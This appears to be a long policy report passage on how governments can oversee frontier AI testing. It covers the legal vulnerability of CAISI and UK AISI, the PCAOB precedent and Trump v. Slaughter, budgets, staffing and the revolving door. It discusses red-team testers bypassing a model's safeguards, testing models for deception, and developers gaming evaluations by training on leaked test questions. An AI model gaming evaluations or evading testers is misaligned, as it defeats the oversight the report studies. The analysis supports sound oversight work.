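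A legal mandate would make CAISI harder to close and might help it recruit. In 2026, however, the White House left CAISI open but removed a director and stopped reports. A law that only listed the center's tasks would not have prevented either action.

The Act also orders a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another Commerce Department office or to a standalone agency within the department. Either move might bring CAISI's head closer to the Commerce Secretary and give its findings more weight, but the Secretary would still control it. Lawmakers have also discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War Department. That would put it under a different cabinet member, but the president can dismiss any of them at will.

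The draft Great American AI Act would write CAISI into law too, but its audit requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them (ArentFox Schiff). Opponents could therefore end the audits just by blocking a renewal. The PCAOB survived because its opponents had to win a vote to abolish it.

### The power to fire board members

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave PCAOB members staggered five-year terms. The SEC could remove a member early only for a serious failing, such as willfully breaking the securities laws or refusing without good reason to enforce them, and only after offering a hearing. SEC commissioners had similar protection from removal by the president.

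Beckstead and Watts, a Nevada accounting firm, challenged this arrangement after the board criticized its audits and began investigating it. The Supreme Court agreed with the firm, 5 to 4, in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). A president who thought a board member was doing a bad job could not fire that member, or freely fire the commissioners who refused to. The Court held that these two layers of protection left the president unable to oversee people enforcing federal law.

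The Court struck down only the board members' protection from dismissal and left the rest of the Act in force. The PCAOB operated as before, except that the SEC could now dismiss its members at will.

The SEC has used that power under leaders from both parties. In late 2021 it replaced every board member except Duane DesParte, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Unveils Ambitious Agenda for Audit Oversight, Standard Setting*. In 2025 SEC Chair Atkins forced out the board's chair, Erica Williams, and invited candidates for all five seats, as Ho reported in *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates, Signals Board Member Salary Cuts*.

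In January 2026 the SEC appointed four new members to the PCAOB and kept George Botic for continuity. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of EY, one of the firms the board inspects. The other new members were an official from the White House budget office, the head of the federal credit union regulator, and a lawyer who had advised a previous board member (Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board Back* (2026)).

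Staggered terms are supposed to make each new administration work with members its predecessor chose, but they offer little protection when someone can end them early. The SEC has replaced nearly the whole Public Company Accounting Oversight Board twice in a little over four years.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The commissioners above the board have probably since lost their protection against removal. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court had upheld that rule in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

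On June 29, 2026, the Court sided with Trump 6–3 and overruled the 1935 decision. It reasoned in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to fire anyone who uses it. The Court found that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies, or sues them in federal court.

Dozens of other commissions have similar powers and protections, and those protections now look precarious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The SEC's powers closely resemble the FTC's, so a president who wanted to remove a PCAOB member could probably fire SEC commissioners until the rest agreed to the removal.

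An AI board that licensed auditors, fined them or wrote binding rules would almost certainly fall under the same principle. Congress could give its members seven-year terms, but the president could fire them at any time.

The Court treated the Federal Reserve as a possible exception because it resembles the early national banks, and on the same day it let a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire stay in the job. A new AI board would have no such history to rely on.

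A more promising exception covers bodies that only investigate and inform, work the Court said may count as helping Congress legislate. Congress might therefore be able to protect the leaders of a body that tested AI models and reported the results, if a separate agency issued any fines or orders. This would resemble having the GAO test models.

The protected body would have difficulty getting access to the models. If it could force a developer to hand over model weights, a court might decide that it was executing the law against a private company and so using executive power. The Court declined to say which powers count as executive. To be safest constitutionally, the body might have to rely on developers' consent or on subpoenas from congressional committees.

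*Slaughter* would change little for the director of CAISI, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint under the Great American AI Act. Whoever appoints an official can normally remove that official unless a law prevents it, and the president can fire the Secretary. The ruling could matter more to the people who run the tests. The Congressional Research Service warns that the ruling may call into question job protections for the civil service, which rest largely on nineteenth-century decisions. Weakening those protections would make it easier to fire a tester who refused to soften a finding.

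### Rules that apply to whoever is in charge

Congress can still regulate how an agency makes decisions, even if it can't protect the people who make them. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a larger majority for some votes. It notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned generally applicable procedural rules.

The details would matter a great deal for an AI board. Suppose a board has three members from the president's party and two from the other party, and its staff bypass the hacking model's safeguards in an afternoon. If publishing that result required four votes, the president could suppress it by firing the two opposition members and leaving their seats empty.

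Suppose instead that the staff must publish a short summary that omits the method of attack within 30 days, unless four members vote to withhold it. Firing the same two members would leave only three, too few to stop publication. The president could nominate more compliant replacements, but if the law required Senate approval, confirming them would take time and attract attention.

The PCAOB's duty to publish has held up better than its members' terms. It kept publishing inspection reports through the upheaval of 2025 and 2026, although the latest set was late. But a duty to publish can't guarantee that the findings are complete, and Kramer suspects that the findings about the Big Four are incomplete. An AI law could deal with this by requiring an AI oversight board to keep all its drafts and show them to the GAO.

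### Money from a levy

The PCAOB is funded by a levy on listed companies, so it doesn't depend on a yearly vote in Congress, but the SEC must still approve its budget. In January 2026 the SEC approved a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026) reports that the levy fell by 18.4%, the chair's pay by 52% to about $323,000, and the other members' pay by 42% to about $317,000.

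Atkins defended the cuts as fiscal discipline and said board members' pay should reflect the ethos of public service. The old salaries, unchanged since 2009, were high partly to attract people from accounting firms. A salary of more than $300,000 is still generous for a public official, and a 9.4% cut doesn't severely weaken an agency.

In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, one board member called for deeper cuts, arguing that the board would need fewer inspectors if it focused on audit firms' quality control systems instead of individual audits. The SEC's chief accountant had suggested such a shift, and the board is now pursuing it, although it will still inspect some individual audits (Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Unveils Draft Strategic Plan for 2026-2030, Seeks Public Feedback*). The change may be sensible for accounting, but an AI board that did the same would spend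 more time reading auditors' procedures and less time retesting models, and few outsiders would notice.

The GAO has to ask Congress for money every year, but it did better over the same period because Congress rejected a plan to halve its budget. A levy moves the budget decision from one group of politicians to another, and the PCAOB's levy gave it to the SEC commissioners, who can also fire the board. An AI law could instead set the levy by formula, such as a fixed share of large developers' revenue, and let the board spend it without approval. Developers would then have less reason to lobby over the amount each year, but legislators would lose their simplest way to restrain a wasteful board.

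### What courts can and cannot correct

A firm that the PCAOB punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. *Free Enterprise Fund* established that a firm could also challenge the board's constitutionality before being punished. A right of appeal would have let Anthropic publicly contest the export controls on its models, instead of having to negotiate their removal in private.

Courts offer much less protection against politically motivated leniency. If a board approved the hacking model to please the White House, the developer would have no reason to appeal, and hospitals worried about attacks would probably have no right to. Court cases are also slow. Slaughter won in the lower courts but was out of office for most of the 15 months before the final ruling.

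Companies can also use the courts to weaken an overseer. PCAOB board members lost their protection from dismissal because a firm under investigation sued the board, and an AI developer facing a large fine would have a strong incentive to sue its overseer too.

### Several enforcers

The SEC can also punish bad auditors, so in principle it could step in if the PCAOB became too lenient. But the two bodies have the same people at the top. In 2025 the SEC brought 68% fewer accounting and auditing cases than in 2024, and the PCAOB completed 27% fewer, according to Cornerstone Research figures in CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC and PCAOB Enforcement Plummets* (2026). The SEC therefore did not make up for the PCAOB's decline. Politics may explain only part of the drop, because new leaders often bring fewer cases while they settle in.

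The SEC has since taken steps toward doing more of the work itself. In March 2026, Gillison and Prentice reported for Reuters that the SEC was hiring a group to police auditing while the PCAOB offered buyouts to some of its staff. They saw signs that the SEC wanted to absorb some of the board's functions. In August, the SEC set up a specialist unit for accounting fraud and auditing misconduct (Cohn 2026, *SEC creates accounting unit in Enforcement*).

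The board still pursues enforcement, however. In November it divided its enforcement staff into five units, including one for "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

State attorneys general would be more independent as second enforcers, because the president can't fire them and most are elected. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan compares their role in the Great American AI Act to the states' role under the Clean Air Act and the federal law on children's online privacy. If Commerce ignored an auditor's warning about the hacking model, an attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports would still know about the warning. If the developer had also misled CAISI about its safeguards, the attorney general could sue.

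Because a federal lawsuit would generally take precedence over a state one, an administration that wanted to help a developer could sue it first and settle cheaply. Congress could prevent this by letting state lawsuits continue unless a judge found the federal case adequate. Having several enforcers makes it harder for one official to protect a company, but it also makes harassment easier. State attorneys general are politicians too, and one running for governor might sue an unpopular AI company over something very minor.

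### Britain's institute without a statute

UK AISI has even less legal protection than the PCAOB. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no act of Parliament establishes it or guarantees its budget. In February 2025 the government did not need a vote to change the institute's name from the AI Safety Institute or to announce that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

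In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that planned AI legislation would make the institute an arm's-length body, which would give it some independence from ministers. Parliament has not passed such a law.

The institute has nevertheless had more influence than CAISI, partly because it is close to politicians. Transformer notes that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. An arm's-length body might find it harder to get a minister's attention if it discovered a dangerous model.

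CAISI and UK AISI have similarly weak legal protection but have fared very differently, so the attitude of the government in power seems to have mattered more than the law. UK AISI could therefore fare worse under a hostile government, which it has not yet faced. It also mostly tests American companies' models, so British ministers have had less commercial reason than American officials to hide bad results.

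### Who should control the overseers

Many people who want elected officials to control such bodies have a principled reason: voters who dislike how a body uses its power should be able to vote out someone responsible for it. The PCAOB, for example, can end an auditor's career, and Atkins describes its levy as working like a tax on public companies. He calls the SEC's oversight "a crucial check" on the board's authority (King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026)).

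The majority in *Slaughter* made the same argument about the whole government. It added that agencies outside the president's control are still subject to politics, because members of Congress gain influence over them instead. It cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice, who joined the dissent.

The argument is strong for AI. The decision whether to delay a model that helps both hackers and defenders depends partly on values, and technical experts have no special right to make it for everyone else. A board that no politician could influence might also come to favor the industry. It would depend on developers for information and perhaps for its members' next jobs, and few other people would follow its work closely.

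But political control has not kept the PCAOB at a distance from the firms it inspects. The SEC, which oversees the board, chose a retired EY partner as its chair. The board has proposed dropping a 2024 rule that requires the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). It also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Each decision may have a good reason, since a former auditor knows the work and rules cost money. Still, firms that want lighter oversight can get it by persuading politicians. Similarly, two technology executives called Trump before he canceled the signing of his first AI order.

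Voters also can't blame a president for suppressing a test result they never hear about. Accountability to voters works reasonably well for public decisions, such as letting a model go on sale, but badly for secret ones, such as deleting a paragraph from a draft.

Congress may also be less willing to give agencies power if the president controls them. Both the dissenters and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers without protecting them from the president. Legislators who distrust the White House may likewise refuse to create an AI board that can stop a release, leaving the country with voluntary tests.

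Congress could avoid some of this conflict by separating the measurement from the decision. Testers would report how long they took to get past the hacking model's safeguards, under rules that made the figure public by default. The president or a cabinet secretary would decide whether the model could go on sale, and would have to give reasons publicly. If testers got past the safeguards in one afternoon, a secretary might still have a good argument for allowing the release, for example that hospitals needed the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

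## Staffing government AI auditors

A law that makes government testers publish how long they took to get past a model's safeguards is useful only if the testers are good at it. If they need three weeks and a skilled criminal needs an afternoon, the published figure will be misleading even if the law protects it from political interference. People who can do this work well are scarce, and AI developers pay them much more than governments do.

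### Skills for each kind of oversight

Testing the hacking model in the running example would take several kinds of specialist. Security researchers would attack the safeguards and judge whether the model's code would work. Engineers would build the practice network and the software tools. Someone would have to read the test records, because a score alone may not reveal that a question was flawed or that the model solved a task by brute force. A test for biological weapons would need biologists in place of the security researchers, but the same engineers could support both.

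An agency that oversees private auditors can employ more generalists than one that does the reviews itself. Stein and colleagues estimate that technical specialists make up 70% to 90% of the relevant staff where the FDA reviews medical devices, but only 20% to 40% where the government oversees private testers of radio devices. An AI board would probably need a higher share of specialists than the radio program, since its inspectors would sometimes have to build a better test than the auditor's.

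A regulator that commissions reviews needs a few people who can write a precise question and recognize a poor answer. A legislative auditor mostly needs investigators who can follow a trail of records, and technical advisers to explain the records.

### An estimate based on other regulators

Stein and colleagues estimated how many people a government would need by scaling existing US regulators to the size of the AI industry. For each regulated industry, they divided the number of public employees who do audit work by the industry's annual revenue, then multiplied by $25 billion, their 2024 revenue figure for US advanced AI.

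The count involved guesswork. The FAA had 5,140 people in its flight standards office, for example, but its workforce plan did not say how many of them did audit work. Stein and colleagues split the staff evenly among the office's duties, which gave 1,370 auditors. The same method gave 452 in the aircraft certification office. The total of 1,822 auditors for a $63 billion industry is about 29 per $1 billion. Applied to AI, that ratio gives about 720 auditors.

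| Industry | Public audit staff | Revenue figure | Estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 36 | $0.36 billion | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | $63 billion | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 11 | $0.81 billion | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | $185 billion | 100–200 |
| Company accounts | 2 | $145 billion | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU might need hundreds of public AI auditors if the risks stay high and a few companies dominate the industry. They call this a rough first estimate.

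The nuclear figure is the least reliable. Its denominator is spending on cybersecurity for nuclear plants instead of the plants' revenue. Revenue is tens of billions of dollars, so using it would cut the estimate to a few dozen people. The published inputs also don't produce the published result, since 36 people and $0.36 billion would give 2,500 auditors for AI.

The accounting figure is too low for a different reason. It counts two SEC employees who deal with the PCAOB but leaves out the PCAOB's own staff of roughly 900. Including them would raise the estimate for AI to about 155. That is within the range for medical devices, which the government examines directly, so an oversight board might save fewer staff than its supporters expect.

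Stein and colleagues acknowledge that revenue is also a poor guide to the amount of auditing work. If AI revenue grew to $100 billion, the aviation comparison would imply a need for about 2,900 auditors, even if developers released no more models than before.

### An estimate based on the work

Stein and colleagues also asked 11 experts from AI developers, regulators, universities and nonprofits how many people it would take to audit one model or major update. The table gives some of the experts' 2024 estimates for the following one to three years, assuming high risks.

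| Task | People | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Review how the company manages risk | 1–2 | 1–4 weeks |
| Run standard automated benchmarks | 1–3 | 1 week |
| Have experts probe for dangerous abilities | 10–100 | 1 month |
| Give the model tools and test for autonomy or deception | 10–100 | 1 month |
| Study how people use the model | 10–100 | 1 month |
| Study wider effects on society | 10–100 | 1 month |
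| Judge the evidence from the model tests | 3–20 | 1 month |
| Test the company's cybersecurity | 2–5 | 1 month |

If a government ran the four largest tests on ten models a year, judged the results itself, and had two to five people managing each round, each model would take 45 to 425 person-months. The government would therefore need about 38 to 354 full-time staff.

That range is too wide to budget from, and the extremes are unlikely because every test would have to come out at its lowest or highest estimate. A government could sensibly start near the low end by testing only for the most serious dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons, and hire more people if those tests kept finding problems.

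### Budgets in Washington, London and Brussels

CAISI's 2026 budget of about $15 million is far too small to employ hundreds of staff. UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many people, according to Transformer. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's because it counts only the $10 million that Congress provides and leaves out a temporary loan. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

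The gap may widen. In October, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the British government would invest another £120 million ($161 million) in the institute. Even spread over four years, that would add more each year than CAISI's entire budget.

IFP, a Washington think tank, has estimated what CAISI would need to carry out its duties under the administration's AI Action Plan. It put the cost at $26 million a year for a limited version of CAISI that ran basic evaluations and wrote baseline standards, and $84 million a year for one that could do everything in the plan.

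Both estimates assume that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and support. IFP adds 10% for other overhead, plus allowances for contractors and computing power. On those assumptions, $84 million would pay for about 185 people, $26 million for about 57, and the current $15 million for about 33. The largest budget would pay for a staff in the low hundreds, as Stein and colleagues suggest, but many of those people would be writing standards or following AI progress abroad.

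IFP also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it gave AI testing the same share of government spending as Britain does. This exaggerates the shortfall, because testing a model costs no more in a large country than in a small one.

The White House has shown some interest in a bigger center. FedScoop (2026) reported in January that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, thought CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". The president's budget request for 2027 includes $27 million for the center, close to the cost of IFP's limited version. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos, so they may have since changed their view of what the center needs.

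Each departure matters in a center this small. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior officials, nearly a tenth of the staff if the center has about 33 people.

The EU's AI Office is harder to compare because the European Commission funds it from broader budgets. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on policy, research funding and other parts of the AI Act. In August 2026, Stan put the enforcement team at 36 people. When outside experts test a model, the team still has to write their instructions, understand their results and defend any penalty in court.

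### Government pay and developer pay

Most white-collar US federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades of ten steps each. The top step of the top grade, GS-15, paid $195,200 in Washington in 2025. UK AISI's best-paid technical specialists earn almost the same amount.

| Employer | Typical pay for technical staff |
|---|---|
| CAISI, on the ordinary federal scale | Up to $195,200 |
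| UK AISI | £65,000–£145,000 (about $87,000–$195,000) |
| EU AI Office | Roughly €50,000–€70,000 in basic pay, plus allowances |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Often $300,000–$500,000 for experienced researchers in 2025, plus shares |

Governments can compete for ordinary engineers. The average US salary for a deep learning engineer in 2024 was between $150,000 and $182,000, according to the job sites that Stein and colleagues consulted. But finding a new way past a leading developer's safeguards may require someone whom the developer would hire at twice a government salary.

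Britain exceeds its civil service pay scale by adding an allowance to base salaries. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, a UK AISI job listing, lists a top package of £145,000, made up of a £68,770 base salary and a £76,230 "technical talent allowance". The institute bases its pension contributions on the base salary alone. Since its top pay is no higher than CAISI's ordinary maximum, Britain's larger staff is probably due to its larger budget and to lower private salaries in London than in San Francisco.

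IFP explains that NIST can already pay more than the GS-15 limit by using special categories for senior scientists or positions outside the usual hiring rules. A Senate bill would extend NIST's authority to hire "critical technical experts" through 2035, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the draft Great American AI Act would let CAISI itself hire such experts and pay them more than the General Schedule allows. Another section would let the Labor Department hire up to 20 AI experts outside the usual process, but at the GS-15 pay level. This would speed up hiring but wouldn't help the department match better offers.

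Nationality and residence rules exclude some candidates regardless of salary. US agencies can generally hire only citizens, although many AI researchers in the country come from abroad. Britain's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but some posts require security vetting. The usual level of vetting requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest normally requires ten.

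Job security used to partly make up for lower government pay, but it now looks weaker in the United States. PYMNTS reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked how the administration could recruit for its new US Tech Force after firing other government technologists. Members of Congress also objected to a proposed $325 million cut to NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

### Whether future jobs make examiners lenient

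Many of the best government testers will have worked for an AI developer or will want to later. This revolving door could make them lenient toward a company that might hire them, but it could also make them more rigorous, because finding a serious flaw demonstrates their skill. Studies of other examiners have found both effects.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases. It measured toughness by the share of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC sued the chief executive. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had generally been tougher than their colleagues, though there were some signs of leniency among those based in Washington.

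Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, followed about 35,000 current and former US bank regulators through their published résumés. More regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if they earned jobs through leniency. The researchers suggest that banks wanted people who understood the rules, which would give regulators a reason to favor complicated rules. Because the study compares states and periods, it can't show whether a particular examiner did a favor for a bank.

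Studies that link examiners to their later employers are less reassuring. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found that credit analysts inflated their ratings of future employers shortly before changing jobs. The analysts worked for private rating agencies, so the problem also occurs outside government.

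Research on PCAOB staff is more favorable. Hendricks, Landsman and Peña-Romera (2022), in *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*, found that large firms had fewer deficiencies in their inspection reports after hiring people from the board, and other signs suggested that their audits had improved. Former inspectors may have taught the firms to do better work, although they could also have taught them what inspectors look for.

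The different results may depend on whom the examiner wants to impress. An SEC lawyer can impress many law firms by winning in open court, while a patent examiner can please one firm by approving its application. AI testers have both incentives. They can impress a developer's security team by getting past the safeguards, or do the company a favor by calling the weakness minor, perhaps in a report nobody else will read. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a tester's likely future employer is often the company under test.

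An agency could therefore let a tester who might join a developer keep attacking that developer's models, but have someone else judge how serious the results are.

### How KPMG learned what inspectors would check

A departing examiner can also do harm by taking secrets to a new job. KPMG wanted to improve its poor results in PCAOB inspections. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had copied confidential documents before leaving. Sweet told his new colleagues which KPMG audits the inspectors planned to examine.

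Cynthia Holder then also moved from the board to KPMG. She obtained further plans from Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the board and was looking for a job at KPMG. KPMG partners had staff recheck and improve the files on some of the chosen audits before the inspectors saw them.

A KPMG partner reported the leak in early 2017, and the firm dismissed the people involved that spring. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges, which also covered cheating by its auditors on training exams.

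Leaked test plans could do more damage in AI than they did in the KPMG case. KPMG still had to correct each file, but an AI developer could train its model on the leaked questions and leave similar weaknesses in place. Leaks would also be harder to control, because a tester can remember a good attack without copying a document. Agencies can limit the damage by showing each tester only part of the plan, changing the questions after someone leaves, and checking whether a developer's results suddenly improve on the old questions but not on new ones.

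A ban on Sweet joining KPMG would have stopped the first leak, but not necessarily one from a serving employee like Wada. An agency also needs to record who opens its inspection plans and find out which staff are applying for jobs.

### Moves between developers and public institutes

Several senior people at the American and British institutes previously worked for AI developers. Paul Christiano, whom Transformer identifies as CAISI's head of AI safety, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind and became UK AISI's chief scientist. Jade Leung worked on governance at OpenAI before joining the British institute, which made her its vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

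Elizabeth Kelly moved in the other direction, from government to industry. She was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, and joined Anthropic in 2025. These moves do not show that anyone acted improperly. They are also little evidence of how common such moves are, because junior testers usually change jobs without news coverage.

The White House removed Collin Burns as CAISI director after four days, partly over his ties to Anthropic. He had joined the company in December 2024, according to MeriTalk reporter Hansen. His replacement, Chris Fall, came from MITRE, a research nonprofit, and had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall had plenty of experience managing government science and no obvious tie to a frontier developer, but he had not spent the previous year at a company that builds the models CAISI tests.

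A general ban on former developer staff would have excluded Christiano, Irving and Leung as well as Burns. Universities, security companies and nonprofit evaluators also have good candidates, but few of them have seen how a frontier developer trains a model or know where to look for problems in its internal records. Burns's removal may also discourage researchers from giving up a developer's salary for a job that could end within a week.

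The conflict of interest was real, but CAISI could have dealt with it more narrowly. It could have required Burns to sell any Anthropic shares and had a deputy handle decisions about Anthropic for a year or two. This would have been awkward in a center that deals with only a few developers, but would have kept his expertise available for the others.

### Cooling-off periods and disclosure

US law makes some senior bank examiners wait one year after leaving the government before they can work for a bank they supervised. The rule does limited harm to their careers because they can join one of thousands of other banks. An AI tester might examine every frontier developer in a year, so the same rule would bar the tester from working for any of them. Anyone who expected to return to a developer would then have a strong reason not to take the government job.

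If the agency assigned each tester to one or two developers, a cooling-off period could cover only those companies. The government could also pay testers while they wait. Six months at the top GS-15 salary would cost about $98,000, which is cheap if it lets the agency recruit someone it would otherwise lose. Many test plans may be out of date after six months, but knowledge of a weakness that a developer never fixed would still be current.

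Disclosure costs less and deters fewer applicants. The agency could require testers to report job talks with a developer as soon as they begin and to stop working on that company's models immediately. It could also publish how many staff it hires from each developer and how many leave for each one, so that Congress would notice if half a testing team moved to the same company. But disclosure depends on staff being honest, and Wada would have been very unlikely to report what he was doing.

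### Higher pay and industry fees

Raising the pay of 100 specialists from $195,200 to $300,000 would cost about $10.5 million a year. That is most of CAISI's current budget but about a tenth of the $100 million a year in the draft Great American AI Act. A $300,000 salary would not match an offer that includes shares in a fast-growing company. But the moves from OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggest that some people will accept less money for public work, and a smaller pay cut should attract more of them.

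Higher salaries might also weaken the incentive to please a future employer, though none of the studies above tests this directly.

Developers could cover the cost. The draft Great American AI Act would let CAISI charge them fees, and Stein and colleagues recommend combining public money with industry fees. If ten developers split the $84 million cost of IFP's larger version equally, each would pay $8.4 million a year. That is 1.7% of revenue for a company just above the draft's $500 million revenue threshold, and less than 0.2% for a company with $5 billion in revenue. A fee based on revenue would be fairer to smaller companies.

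Fees alone would not solve the hiring problem, because an agency with plenty of money still can't make competitive offers if the law caps its salaries. It would also need legal permission to pay more.

### Borrowed and shared staff

Governments can also borrow experts. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows temporary assignments from universities, some nonprofits, and state and local governments, and other federal agencies can lend staff. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also mentions guest researchers. A university biologist could spend a year designing tests and then return to an academic job. That biologist would have less reason to please an AI developer than someone who hopes to work for one.

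IFP regards these assignments as stopgaps that could not staff even a limited CAISI. Borrowed staff leave just as they have learned the work. Under the draft Great American AI Act, an outside fellow also could not do AI work for an agency until both the fellow and the agency head certified that the fellow would not perform "inherently governmental functions". The fellow could presumably run a test, but a permanent employee would have to make any decision that bound a developer.

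Developers could also lend staff, who know their own company's systems best. But an employee on loan who expects to return to the company has a conflict of interest, especially when testing a rival's model. It would be safer for developers' engineers to answer questions and set up access while independent staff collect and judge the evidence.

Sharing specialists would reduce the number each agency needs. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with other departments that already employ the experts. Agencies can also pay CAISI to evaluate models for them instead of each building its own team. Sharing between countries is harder because of security clearances, and it can collapse quickly, as the White House's request to hold back models from British testers showed.

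### AI tools for auditors

AI systems can already run the same attack many times, vary its wording and sort through the results. They could also read the hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning that human evaluators now have to check. If tools like these halved the human work in the four largest tests above, a government that tested ten models a year would need about 21 to 188 people instead of 38 to 354.

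AI tools would reduce staffing needs more than costs, because running many AI agents is expensive. IFP's $84 million version of CAISI includes only about $6 million for computing. An agency that relied heavily on AI tools would probably need more, and might pay some of it to the companies it was testing.

The most capable tools are likely to come from those same companies. A model might miss a weakness it shares with the model under test, and a developer might learn the agency's methods if the tool ran on the developer's computers. The agency could run the tools on its own machines where possible and compare results from models made by different companies.

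A government audit office should test its AI tools on planted flaws, as it would test human auditors. Human testers would need to repeat a sample of the tools' work, including cases where the tools found nothing. For the hacking model, AI agents might try thousands of attacks overnight while two security researchers looked for one the agents had not tried.
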